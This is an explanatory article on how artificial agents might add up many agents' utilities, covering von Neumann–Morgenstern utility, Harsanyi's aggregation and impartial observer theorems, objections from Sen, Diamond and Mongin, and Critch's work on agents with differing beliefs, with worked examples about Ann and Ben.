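# Adding up many agents' utilities in utilitarian decision rules for artificial agents

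## What does a machine do when it maximises the sum of many agents' utilities?

An artificial agent that follows a utilitarian decision rule works out how well each available action would turn out for each affected party, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. The rule comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that Jeremy Bentham proposed in the late eighteenth century. It holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, with each person counting equally. Economists later gave the theory a mathematical form. Researchers in machine ethics, the field concerned with making machines behave ethically, took an early interest in it because a rule that consists of multiplying and adding looks like something a computer could follow.

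The decider and those affected by its decisions can all be agents, so in this section "the machine" means the artificial agent that decides, and "agents" means those whose utilities it counts. These may be people and, on some views, animals or other machines.

### Utilities and lotteries

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Take a machine that has to choose among four options, P, Q, R and S. The choice affects two people, Ann and Ben. Each option leads to one certain outcome, and their utilities for these outcomes are:

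| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Ann likes P and R equally and Q least. Ben likes Q best, then S, then P, then R. If the numbers only record rankings, they are mostly arbitrary, and Ben's could just as well be 2, 4, 1 and 3 for P, Q, R and S. The gaps between the numbers need some further basis to mean anything, and the standard way to provide one is to ask about gambles.

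A lottery is a choice that leads to several outcomes with stated probabilities. Its expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. For Ben, a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of Q and a 40 per cent chance of R has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, the same as his utility for S. This means that he is indifferent when choosing between S for certain and that lottery. One could also find his utility for S by setting his worst option at 0 and his best at 10, then raising the chance of Q in the lottery until he is indifferent between it and S. For P, he becomes indifferent when the chance of Q is 10 per cent, so his utility for P is 1. Ann's utility of 2 for S means that she would swap it for a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of P and an 80 per cent chance of Q.

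In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that this works for any agent whose preferences over lotteries are orderly enough. "Orderly enough" comes to four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, even if only to be indifferent between them.
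- Transitivity: an agent that ranks one lottery at least as high as another, and that one at least as high as a third, also ranks the first at least as high as the third.
- Continuity: if a lottery lies between a better one and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as it. This rules out outcomes of infinite value.
- Independence: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing both in the same proportion with some further lottery leaves the preference as it was.

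For any agent that meets the four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A function derived from preferences in this way is called a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that typical people do not conform to the theory, so a machine that assigns Ben a utility function probably treats his preferences as a little more consistent than they are.

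### The arbitrary zero and unit

The theorem leaves the scale and zero point of an agent's utility function open. If u is a utility function, a is a positive number and b is any number, then a·u + b describes the same preferences as u. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the ranking of lotteries by expected utility stays the same. For example, tripling Ann's utilities and adding 5 gives 35, 5, 35 and 11 for P, Q, R and S. The gamble between P and Q that she found exactly as good as S now has an expected utility of 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 5 = 11, which is still equal to the utility of S.

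Other changes can misrepresent Ann's preferences. Squaring her numbers preserves the ranking of the four options, but it gives S a value of 4 and the gamble a value of 20, so the function wrongly represents her as preferring the gamble.

Utility scales are usually compared to temperature scales. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which doesn't change the temperature itself. All admissible scales share the same ratios of differences, as the philosopher John Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*. For Ben, the step from R to S is 6 and the step from S to Q is 4, and the ratio of those steps is three to two on any scale that represents his preferences. But the 0 at R and the 10 at Q are arbitrary, and it means nothing that Ann's highest number is also 10.

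### Preference and wellbeing

"Utility" sounds like an amount of something good, and that has been one of its meanings. *‘Utility’* (Broome, 1999) traces the word from Bentham, who used it for an object's tendency to produce benefit or happiness. The economist W. S. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition in the 1870s, but later economists used the word for the good produced, meaning how well off a person is. Expected utility theory added a technical sense, in which utility is only the value of a function that represents someone's preferences.

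People sometimes prefer what is worse for their own wellbeing. A parent may prefer that her child get the last dose of a medicine, though she would be better off taking it herself. Even if a person always prefers what is better for her, her utilities also reflect her attitude to risk. Suppose Ben's wellbeing could be measured, and is 0 in R, 3.6 in S and 10 in Q. If he dislikes gambling with his wellbeing, he may refuse to give up S for a 50 per cent chance of Q and accept only when the chance reaches 60 per cent. His utility for S is then 6, as in the table. A square-root curve would fit these numbers, and on that curve his utility of 1 for P corresponds to a wellbeing of just 0.1. If Ann's wellbeing matches her utilities, P beats Q by 1 unit when we add utilities but by only 0.1 when we add wellbeing.

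Economists disagreed about how much this matters. Kenneth Arrow warned in 1951 that the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale has no special ethical significance. He pointed out that one could just as well use the square of the scale and describe people as maximising the expected square root of their utility. Treating the scale as ethically special would let "the tastes of individuals for gambling" govern the distribution of income. John Harsanyi, the best-known defender of adding such utilities, held in 1975 that they express the importance people attach to their needs and interests, and so have a legitimate place in ethics. Broome thinks the word "utility" misled Harsanyi here, because the functions exist to describe choices under risk and nothing in their definition ties them to importance in an ethically relevant sense. He also thinks Harsanyi had a much better reply in his own theorem, which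 derives a weighted sum from conditions on individual and collective preference.

The utility functions that a machine infers from people's choices represent their preferences. If its designers want it to promote total wellbeing, they must also assume what Broome calls Bernoulli's Hypothesis, that a person's utility rises linearly with her wellbeing, so that risk to wellbeing is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome finds this very implausible on its face, though he grants that it has a theoretical defence. Designers who care only about satisfying preferences don't need the hypothesis, but they do need to explain why a taste for gambling should affect who gets what.

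### The sum rule

For each action a, the machine computes

score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Σₒ P(o | a) × uᵢ(o)

and takes the action with the highest score. The inner sum runs over the possible outcomes o. It multiplies the probability of each outcome, given the action, by agent i's utility for that outcome, and so yields agent i's expected utility. The outer sum runs over the agents and multiplies each one's expected utility by a weight wᵢ before adding.

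Apart from a list of possible actions, the rule has four inputs: the agents, their utility functions, their weights and the probabilities. Only the probabilities are straightforwardly predictions of what will happen. Even the list of agents is hard to specify. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) tried to write the rule down for a cellular automaton, a toy universe of cells that change state by fixed laws. He observes that economists' versions of utilitarianism take the agents and their utility functions as given, whereas a universe of cells has no labels showing which patterns are agents or what they want.

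If Ann and Ben both have a weight of 1, the totals are 11 for P, 10 for Q, 10 for R and 8 for S, so the machine picks P. It can also score actions with uncertain outcomes. A coin toss between P and Q gives Ann an expected utility of 5 and Ben 5.5, for a total of 10.5, halfway between the scores of P and Q. The score of a lottery is always the average of the scores of its outcomes, because averaging over outcomes and adding over agents can go in either order. The machine can therefore never do better by tossing a coin than by taking the best option outright. It behaves like a single von Neumann–Morgenstern agent whose utility function is the weighted total.

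P ranks above R even without adding utilities, because it is just as good for Ann and better for Ben. An option is Pareto-dominated when another is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one, so P Pareto-dominates R. This comparison uses only each person's own ranking, so it holds whatever zero and unit we choose for Ann and for Ben. The rest of the ordering is less robust. The totals tie the dominated option R with Q, and they put S last, although no option dominates S and it is nobody's worst outcome.

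Doubling Ben's numbers gives 2, 20, 0 and 12. These are a·u + b with a = 2 and b = 0, so they describe exactly the same preferences. The totals become 12, 20, 10 and 14, and the machine picks Q, even though nothing about Ann, Ben or the options has changed. Oesterheld notes that u and 2·u represent a set of preferences equally well, but 2·u makes those preferences count for more in a sum.

Moving the zero does less damage. Add 100 to each of Ben's numbers and all four totals go up by 100, which leaves the order alone. (This holds only while the same agents are on the list whichever option the machine takes. If one of the options would bring a new agent into existence, the position of that agent's zero affects the result as well.)

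Changing the unit of Ben's utility function so that all his utilities double has the same effect as doubling his weight, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the units are fixed. The sum therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that a gain to one agent is larger or smaller than a gain to another. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not supply one, because it deals with one agent at a time. One common response is rescaling, which changes the zero and unit of each agent's utility function by a common procedure before adding.

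### Early ethical machines

In 1982, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that would generalise from the existing literature to one or more consistent ethical systems and then work out their consequences. The computer scientist James Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, was more specific about what the calculation might be. A robot that judged actions by their results would need to describe the current situation, generate possible actions, predict the situation each would lead to, and evaluate those situations. Gips placed the ethics in the evaluation and gave its general form as the weighted sum Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ measures the pleasure, happiness or goodness that person i receives. This is the sum rule without the probabilities, because the robot predicts a single situation for each action.

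Gips used the weights to distinguish moral outlooks. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which simplifies the calculations. An altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight, and a utilitarian weighs all persons equally. Gips also mentioned giving extra weight to the worse off, to answer the complaint that maximising the total can come at the expense of a few unlucky people. He asked who counts as a person, and his examples included fetuses, whales and robots. He wrote that theories of this kind face "a tremendous problem of measurement", because nobody knows how to predict people's wellbeing in a way that is additive or even comparable, though these theories might look like the most scientific ones to program.

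The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen built Jeremy, a program that implements Jeremy Bentham's theory, and describe it in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). For each action and each person it affects, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three levels of likelihood. Jeremy converts the pleasure levels to 2, 1, 0, –1 or –2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two numbers for each person, and adds up the products for each action. It then displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

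Suppose an action has a middling chance of being very pleasurable for Ann and is very likely to be somewhat displeasurable for Ben. Jeremy scores it at 2 × 0.5 – 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. An alternative that is very likely to be somewhat pleasurable for Ann, and neutral for Ben, scores higher, at 0.8. These scores are based on amounts of pleasure, not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The unit is arbitrary, so the programmers stipulated that "very pleasurable" counts as 2 and neutral as 0 for everyone. The menu's wording therefore fixes every interpersonal comparison. This may be good enough for an adviser whose user rates everyone's pleasure by the same standard, but it would not help a machine that had to start from Ann's and Ben's separate choices.

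Anderson and colleagues thought that an ideal version of such a program might follow Bentham's theory better than people do, because it would do the sums strictly, stay impartial and consider every possible action. They moved on from it because most ethicists, they wrote, believe the theory conflicts with intuition, not because of problems with measurement. For example, the theory could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, each of which a stronger duty can override, and used machine learning to extract a principle for settling conflicts between duties from cases on which ethicists agreed. They also declined to combine the duties in a weighted sum, because they thought linear weights could not express how the duties affect one another.

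## Why add utilities, and when does the argument for adding them fail?

Bentham, Gips and the designers of Jeremy all added up what each person stood to gain or lose. A machine could also combine utilities in other ways, such as by multiplying everyone's gains or looking only at the worst-off person. Bentham said to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects, but he gave no reasons for summing, according to Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) says that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare also took summing for granted.

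In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) derived a weighted sum of utilities from premises that do not mention adding them.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi was thinking of a society and an observer who judges what is best for it. If a machine takes the observer's place, the premises are:

- Each agent's preferences over lotteries meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so each agent has a utility function.
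- The machine's own ranking of lotteries meets the four conditions too.
- If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the machine. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that the machine's utility function is a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Many authors use a stronger third premise, under which the machine prefers one lottery to another if the first is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. Both versions compare lotteries before anyone knows how they will turn out, so economists call them "ex ante" principles.

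Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that is easy to adapt to Ann and Ben. Ann's and Ben's utilities, in that order, were 10 and 1 for P, 0 and 10 for Q, 10 and 0 for R, and 2 and 6 for S. We add an outcome Z that gives both of them 0. We call the machine's utility function U and set U(Z) = 0.

A lottery with a 20 per cent chance of R, a 60 per cent chance of Q and a 20 per cent chance of Z gives Ann an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and Ben 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as they get from S. Both are therefore indifferent between S and the lottery, so the machine must be too. Since the machine ranks lotteries by expected utility, U(S) = 0.2 × U(R) + 0.6 × U(Q). If w₁ is U(R)/10 and w₂ is U(Q)/10, then U(S) = 2w₁ + 6w₂.

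P takes one more step, because a lottery that matched it directly would need a 100 per cent chance of R plus a 10 per cent chance of Q, which is impossible. A coin toss between P and Z gives Ann an expected utility of 5 and Ben 0.5, and so does a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of R, a 5 per cent chance of Q and a 45 per cent chance of Z. Half of U(P) is therefore 0.5 × U(R) + 0.05 × U(Q), so U(P) is 10w₁ + w₂. The same halving works for every outcome between the two people's best and worst, so the machine's utility is always w₁ times Ann's plus w₂ times Ben's. With the stronger Pareto premise, both weights are positive, because R is better than Z for Ann and no worse for Ben, while Q is better than Z for Ben and no worse for Ann.

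Utilities add because expected utility averages over outcomes. Under the Pareto premise, we can then replace a situation in which Ann and Ben both receive something with one in which each has a separate chance of receiving it.

The proof relies on Z, which the machine may be unable to bring about. Harsanyi's proof assumed that different people's outcomes can be freely recombined, an assumption that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report he stated only in 1992. They think it harmless, since ethics can consider merely possible situations, and they note that the theorem also holds without it. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) lists an AI acting for a group of humans among the possible applications and gives a short proof without the assumption, using linear algebra. If some part of the machine's utility function were not a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions, one could shift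 probability between outcomes in a way that changed the machine's expected utility but left every agent's unchanged.

Such a shift is possible with the original four options. In the first lottery, each option has a 25 per cent chance. In the second, P has a 35 per cent chance, S 30, Q 21 and R 14. Ann's expected utility is 5.5 in both lotteries, and Ben's is 4.25. If the designers use equal weights but add a bonus of 1 to S because it is the least unequal option, the machine will prefer the second lottery because S is more likely in it, even though Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the two.

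*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies this to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for advanced AI to do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The post recommends dropping any extra term for equality, on the grounds that the premises are more trustworthy than the intuition behind the term. One can also keep the intuition and reject a premise. For example, one coin toss gives Ann and Ben either 10 each or 0 each, while another chooses between Q and R, so one of them gets 10 and the other gets 0. Both tosses give each person an expected utility of 5, so Pareto indifference requires the machine to treat them as equally good. But only the second toss is certain to leave Ann and Ben unequal. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality of wellbeing is valuable in itself therefore has a principled reason to reject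 the Pareto premise for lotteries.

Real machines will probably meet the premises only roughly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a decider that violates the Pareto principle only slightly still uses something close to a weighted sum of the agents' utilities.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not fix the weights. A machine with weights of 1 and 1 picks P, and one that doubles Ben's weight picks Q, yet both satisfy all the premises. Danan et al. state in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem* that Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign, while a Pareto principle for preferences rules out negative ones. Hänni points out that a decider who *minimised* the sum of everyone's utilities would satisfy Pareto indifference.

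The weights may also not be unique. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin explain that the weights are unique if, for each agent, there are two lotteries such that the agent prefers one to the other and all the other agents are indifferent. If Ann and Ben had identical preferences, no such lotteries would exist for either of them, and any split of their combined weight would give the same decisions.

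Equal weights require a further premise. d'Aspremont and Mongin use anonymity, the condition that the ranking stays the same if two agents swap their utility numbers. This makes sense only if a 10 for Ann already means the same as a 10 for Ben, so the interpersonal comparison has to come from a source other than anonymity. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gets equal weights in another way, using comparable alternatives that are not among the available options.

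### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had published a different argument in 1953, which does give equal weights. It starts from the idea that, judged impartially, the better outcome overall is the one a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer if they had an equal chance of becoming each of the people affected.

If P is chosen, the observer has a 50 per cent chance each of being Ann, with a utility of 10, or Ben, with a utility of 1. If the observer can use Ann's and Ben's numbers as they stand, the expected utility is 5.5 for P, 5 for Q and R, and 4 for S. Each figure is half the equally weighted total given earlier.

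Using the numbers as they stand is the step that needs defending. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk spell out Harsanyi's assumption about sympathy, which is that the observer, if put in Ann's place with her tastes and other traits, would rank lotteries exactly as Ann does. The observer's utility for being Ann is then a positive multiple of Ann's own utility plus a constant, and the same holds for Ben. But this assumption doesn't determine the two multiples. An observer who thinks that moving from Ben's worst outcome to his best is twice as big an improvement as the same move for Ann will count Ben's utilities double, and so will choose Q. Equal chances of being Ann or Ben therefore give their utilities equal weight only if the observer has already put those utilities on comparable scales.

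Different observers could make agents' utilities comparable in different ways. In *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, Mongin (2001) reconstructed the argument axiom by axiom and found that it depends on observers having uniform "extended preferences", meaning preferences over being a given person in a given situation. Without this uniformity, each observer arrives at a different sum. Mongin also considers the assumption of equal chances problematic.

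The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device but reached a different rule. He did not let the people behind his "veil of ignorance" use probabilities, and he argued that they would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. With Ann's and Ben's numbers, that is S, where the worse-off person has 2, compared with 1 in P and 0 in Q and R. The argument for adding therefore depends on the observer treating uncertainty about who they will be as an ordinary gamble, to which expected utility theory applies.

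### Is the sum a sum of wellbeing?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not match wellbeing. Sen called these utilities V-values and wrote that there is "no obligation to talk about V-values only" when discussing people's welfare. An increasing, nonlinear function of someone's V-values ranks sure outcomes in the same order, and the theorem does not rule out that this function, rather than the V-values themselves, measures the person's wellbeing.

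Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example with a square-root curve like the one used for Ben earlier. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. Two people with a wellbeing of 5 each then have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other 0, total wellbeing is the same but total utility is only about 3.2. A machine that adds these utilities therefore gives priority to the worse off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism and treat it as a rival of utilitarianism. Under the theorem, the right attitude to inequality between people must still match the right attitude to risk within one life.

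Harsanyi accused Sen of proposing a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", in which we would maximise a sum of people's utilities but refuse to call the result utilitarian. Greaves thinks Harsanyi failed to grasp the objection but was right to resist it. On her account, words like "wellbeing" and "happiness" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory. She compares this to a warehouse in which we can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" could refer to volume, side length or the area of a face. If she is right, Sen and Weymark were defending a quantity that nobody had defined. Harsanyi proposed one way to make the notion of wellbeing precise and showed that utilitarianism is true on that definition.

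This reply works only if no other measure of wellbeing is better justified. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk examine several candidates and find that each relies on an assumption. Counting how many years in one state of health are worth one year in another assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. Counting just-noticeable steps of pleasure means that a more sensitive person automatically gains more from the same improvement. But someone who believes, as Bentham did, that pleasure comes in definite amounts can accept one of these assumptions and keep Sen's objection. Jeremy's five levels of pleasure make sense only on such a view.

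The alternative is to argue for Bernoulli's Hypothesis, the claim that risk to wellbeing is neither good nor bad in itself. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk sketch an indirect argument for it. If wellbeing is comparable between people and it does not matter who has which level, the theorem's premises imply that everyone's utility depends on wellbeing in the same way, so the same attitude to risk must be correct for everyone. Neutrality seems the natural candidate because it favours neither caution nor daring. But this argument is about what is good for people, so it does not apply to utility functions that a machine infers from their choices.

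Greaves accepts another part of the objection. Even if each person's utility rises linearly with wellbeing, the theorem yields only a *weighted* sum of wellbeing, for the reasons given above.

Designers who only want a machine to act on people's preferences can avoid most of this dispute if they are careful about what the machine's ranking means. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome (1991) calls the usual Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links what individuals *prefer* to what is *good* overall. He would instead link preferences to what should come about, or each person's good to the general good. A machine built on preferences fits the first pairing, so its designers may say that it does what people's preferences jointly support. They need a further argument to claim that it does what is best for those people.

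### Fair lotteries

Suppose two patients, Ann and Ben, have equal claims to a single kidney. Option Q gives it to Ben, and option R gives it to Ann. With equal weights both options score 10, and so does a coin toss between them. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that the toss is better because it gives both patients a fair chance. No choice of weights can rank the toss above both options, because the sum rule never scores a toss above the better of its two outcomes.

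Diamond objects to the premise that the machine's own ranking meets the four conditions, in particular Independence. Ann's and Ben's preferences may each meet all four, but Diamond claims that a fair-minded decider's ranking need not, because fairness depends on how chances are spread across people.

Harsanyi thought that the rules of rational choice apply to collective decisions as much as to private ones. In the title of a 1975 reply to critics, he asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". A more accommodating reply is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over, and Ann may mind it less. If each patient's utility is 1 after losing a toss and 0 after being passed over, the toss scores 11 and the machine will choose it without any change to the sum rule.

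This reply works only if the patients care about the procedure. If they don't, and fairness matters anyway, the designers must give the machine a concern for fairness that no agent has, which Pareto indifference rules out. And if designers may split one outcome into two whenever a choice looks inconsistent, Independence no longer rules out any choices.

Diamond's view is also difficult for a machine to act on. Suppose the machine ranks the toss above both Q and R, and the coin lands in Ben's favour. The machine can now give Ben the kidney or toss again. If it compares only future outcomes, its choice is the same as before and tossing is still better, so it never hands over the kidney. To stop, it has to take into account that Ann has already had her chance. This makes "Ben gets the kidney after a toss" a different outcome from "Ben gets the kidney", as in the accommodating reply. A designer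 can at least include the toss in the description of the outcomes and ask the patients what they think of it.

### Weaker premises

Diamond's objection might suggest that the argument stands or falls with expected utility theory. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, showed that one can drop Completeness, Continuity and Independence, for the individuals and for the collective ranking alike, and still derive how the collective ranking must look. They start with a single ranking of the prospects that any person might face, where a prospect is a lottery over levels of wellbeing. This ranking applies to everyone, so it has the comparisons between people built in. They add three premises:

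- If everyone faces the same prospect under one lottery as under another, the two lotteries are equally good.
- If everyone is certain to fare alike, lotteries rank in the same order as the prospect that everyone shares.
- Swapping people's places in one branch of a lottery makes no difference to how good it is.

P gives Ann 10 and Ben 1. If these numbers are comparable levels of wellbeing, the premise about swapping implies that P is as good as a coin toss between P and its mirror image, which gives Ann 1 and Ben 10. In that toss, each person has an even chance of 10 or 1, so it is as good as a toss that gives them both 10 or both 1. How good P is overall therefore depends only on how good an even chance of 10 or 1 is for a single person.

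This is the question the impartial observer faces, but here we reach it without assuming an observer. If the ranking of prospects satisfies expected utility theory, the machine ranks options by expected total utility, even though we never assumed that its own ranking satisfies the theory. Other rankings of prospects lead to other collective rankings. For example, if a prospect is only as good as its worst possible result, the machine will choose S, as Rawls would. McCarthy and colleagues derive a rule of this type, as well as incomplete collective rankings, from suitable rankings of prospects. So we can derive a collective ranking from individual ones without expected utility theory, but we need some version of it to derive addition.

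Someone who favours fair lotteries, as Diamond does, must reject the premise about swapping as well as Independence. Even without Independence, that premise makes the coin toss between Q and R exactly as good as Q, because R is Q with the two people's places swapped.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas later kept Independence but dropped continuity and completeness, in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019). If the population is finite and the full set of Pareto conditions holds, the collective ranking is still given by a sum of utilities, though each utility may be a list of numbers. Such a list can represent the preferences of a person for whom no amount of one good makes up for a loss of another, or who cannot compare the two.

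One can also argue for adding utilities without using probabilities. Harsanyi relied on a third theorem, which the economist Marcus Fleming first proved in 1952, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reconstruct its proof. The main premise is separability: if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, how well off everyone else is doesn't affect which outcome is better. The proof uses a small gain for Ann as its unit and divides Bob's possible gains into steps, each worth exactly as much, morally, as that gain. It does the same for a third person, Cat, and then uses Bob's first step to divide up the rest of Ann's scale. Separability guarantees that a step keeps its value whatever the others have, so we can convert everyone's steps into steps for one person and count them. The outcome with the most steps is best.

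The construction needs at least three people and some technical assumptions about continuity. It also changes what the numbers mean. A step measures how much a gain counts morally compared with someone else's gain, and it need not match the utility function we would recover from Ann's or Bob's choices between gambles. A designer who used this construction would have to give the machine judgements about trade-offs between people from the start.

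### Agents who disagree about the facts

Ann and Ben may want different things, but so far they have agreed on the probabilities, such as a lottery's 60 per cent chance of Q. People who commission a machine together will often disagree about probabilities too. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) examines what a machine should do for two such parties, for example a couple with a household robot or two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system.

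In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will see a cake and then give it all to Alice, give it all to Bob, or split it equally. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half a cake and 0 from none. They disagree about how the cake will look through the robot's camera. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will have a red tint and gives a green tint a 10 per cent chance, while Bob believes the reverse. Each knows the other's view but isn't persuaded by it.

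One policy is to split the cake whatever its colour, which gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Another is to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this second policy by their own beliefs, so both prefer it to the split. It works like a bet that each is confident of winning.

Suppose a robot looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights, r for Alice and 1 – r for Bob. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 – r), and splitting the cake scores 20r + 20(1 – r) = 20. These scores don't depend on the cake's colour. If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets the whole cake and Alice expects 0. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake and each gets 20. If r is above 2/3, Alice always gets the whole cake. At exactly 1/3, the robot could use the colour to break the tie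 between splitting the cake and giving it to Bob, but Alice can still expect at most 20. The same is true for Bob at 2/3. So no fixed weights reproduce the bet, and under any of them at least one of the two expects less than 27.

The trouble is that the robot does the sum afresh, with the old weights, after it has seen the colour. Fixed weights would be enough if it chose its whole plan in advance and used each person's own beliefs to calculate that person's expected utility. With equal weights, the bet then scores 27 and the split scores 20. Critch's main result, Theorem 8, describes how a robot that decides step by step must behave in order to carry out such a plan. After the observations o, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

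score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Pᵢ(o) × Eᵢ[uᵢ | o, a]

Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability agent i assigned to those observations, given the robot's past actions, and the last term is agent i's expected utility under its own beliefs. Each agent's weight is therefore multiplied by how strongly that agent expected what the robot saw.

Suppose the weights start out equal and the cake looks red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90 per cent of the total weight, which is above the 2/3 at which the robot gives her the whole cake. If the cake looks green, the shares are reversed and Bob gets the whole cake. The robot divides the cake the same way whenever Alice's starting share of the weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

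The formula resembles Bayes' rule for updating beliefs because, as Critch proves, any plan that cannot be improved for Alice or Bob without a loss to the other is the best plan for some imaginary problem involving a hidden coin. The coin is tossed at the start, with probabilities w₁ and w₂ for its two sides. On one side, the world works as Alice believes and the robot's goal is to maximise her utility function; on the other, the same is true for Bob. The robot never sees the coin but learns about it from its observations, and this learning shifts the weights, even though the observations reveal nothing about whose interests matter more. When Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, the extra factors are equal and cancel, so the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

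The shift can become large over time. Suppose Alice gave each of 30 observations a 60 per cent chance and Bob gave each of them 50 per cent. Alice's weight relative to Bob's grows by a factor of 1.2 with each observation, or about 237 in total. If they started with equal weights, Bob now has less than half a per cent of the total, even though each of his forecasts was only slightly worse than hers. This is fair by the standards of the original agreement, because Bob accepted the terms expecting to come out ahead. It might still be a poor design for a machine meant to keep serving both of them.

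Critch acknowledges that the policy "maximise Alice's utility and ignore Bob" also meets his condition, so the condition does not determine which bargain the parties should strike. He also assumes that they have already learned everything they want to learn from each other. If Alice knew that Bob had seen something she had not, she would want his information before betting against him.

### Spurious agreement

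Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but they can't both be right about the camera. If p is the true chance that the cake looks red, Alice's expected utility from the bet is 30p and Bob's is 30(1 – p), which always add up to 30. The split gives them 40 in total, so a machine with equal weights and any single view about the camera would choose the split. The two figures of 27 come from incompatible forecasts, so they can't both be correct. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the bet is worse than the split for both of them.

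Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, called agreement of this kind spurious. He argued that society has no good reason to follow a shared preference when people hold it for conflicting reasons. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident. Greaves reports a related argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that individuals are sovereign over their tastes, but their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference.

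Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people hold different beliefs. Later authors tried to repair it by restricting the Pareto premise. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) describes the best-known repair, by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler in 2004, which requires the collective ranking to respect unanimous preferences only where everyone assigns the same probabilities to the relevant events. The collective utility function is then a weighted sum of individual ones, and the collective belief is a weighted average of individual beliefs. If Alice's and Bob's beliefs count equally, the machine gives red a 50 per cent chance and splits the cake.

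Even agreement about probabilities can mislead when people agree only because they lack each other's information. Suppose a cake is in one of three cupboards. Ann has found the left one empty, and Ben has found the right one empty. Each gives the middle cupboard a 50 per cent chance, so both would choose a prize worth 12 if the cake is in an outer cupboard over a prize worth 10 if it is in the middle. Yet together they have enough information to know that it is in the middle. Pivato and Tchouante call this problem complementary ignorance. It also counts against averaging beliefs, since the average of Ann's and Ben's would still give the middle cupboard only a 50 per cent chance.

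Another problem arises when some people withhold judgment. Kurata and Nakamura (2025, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*) studied agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to settle every comparison. They tested a principle that respects unanimity even when some of the people counted in it have expressed no opinion. In most cases, the principle made one person's tastes decide everything. They attribute this to spurious unanimity, which can arise in this setting even if everyone has the same set of possible beliefs.

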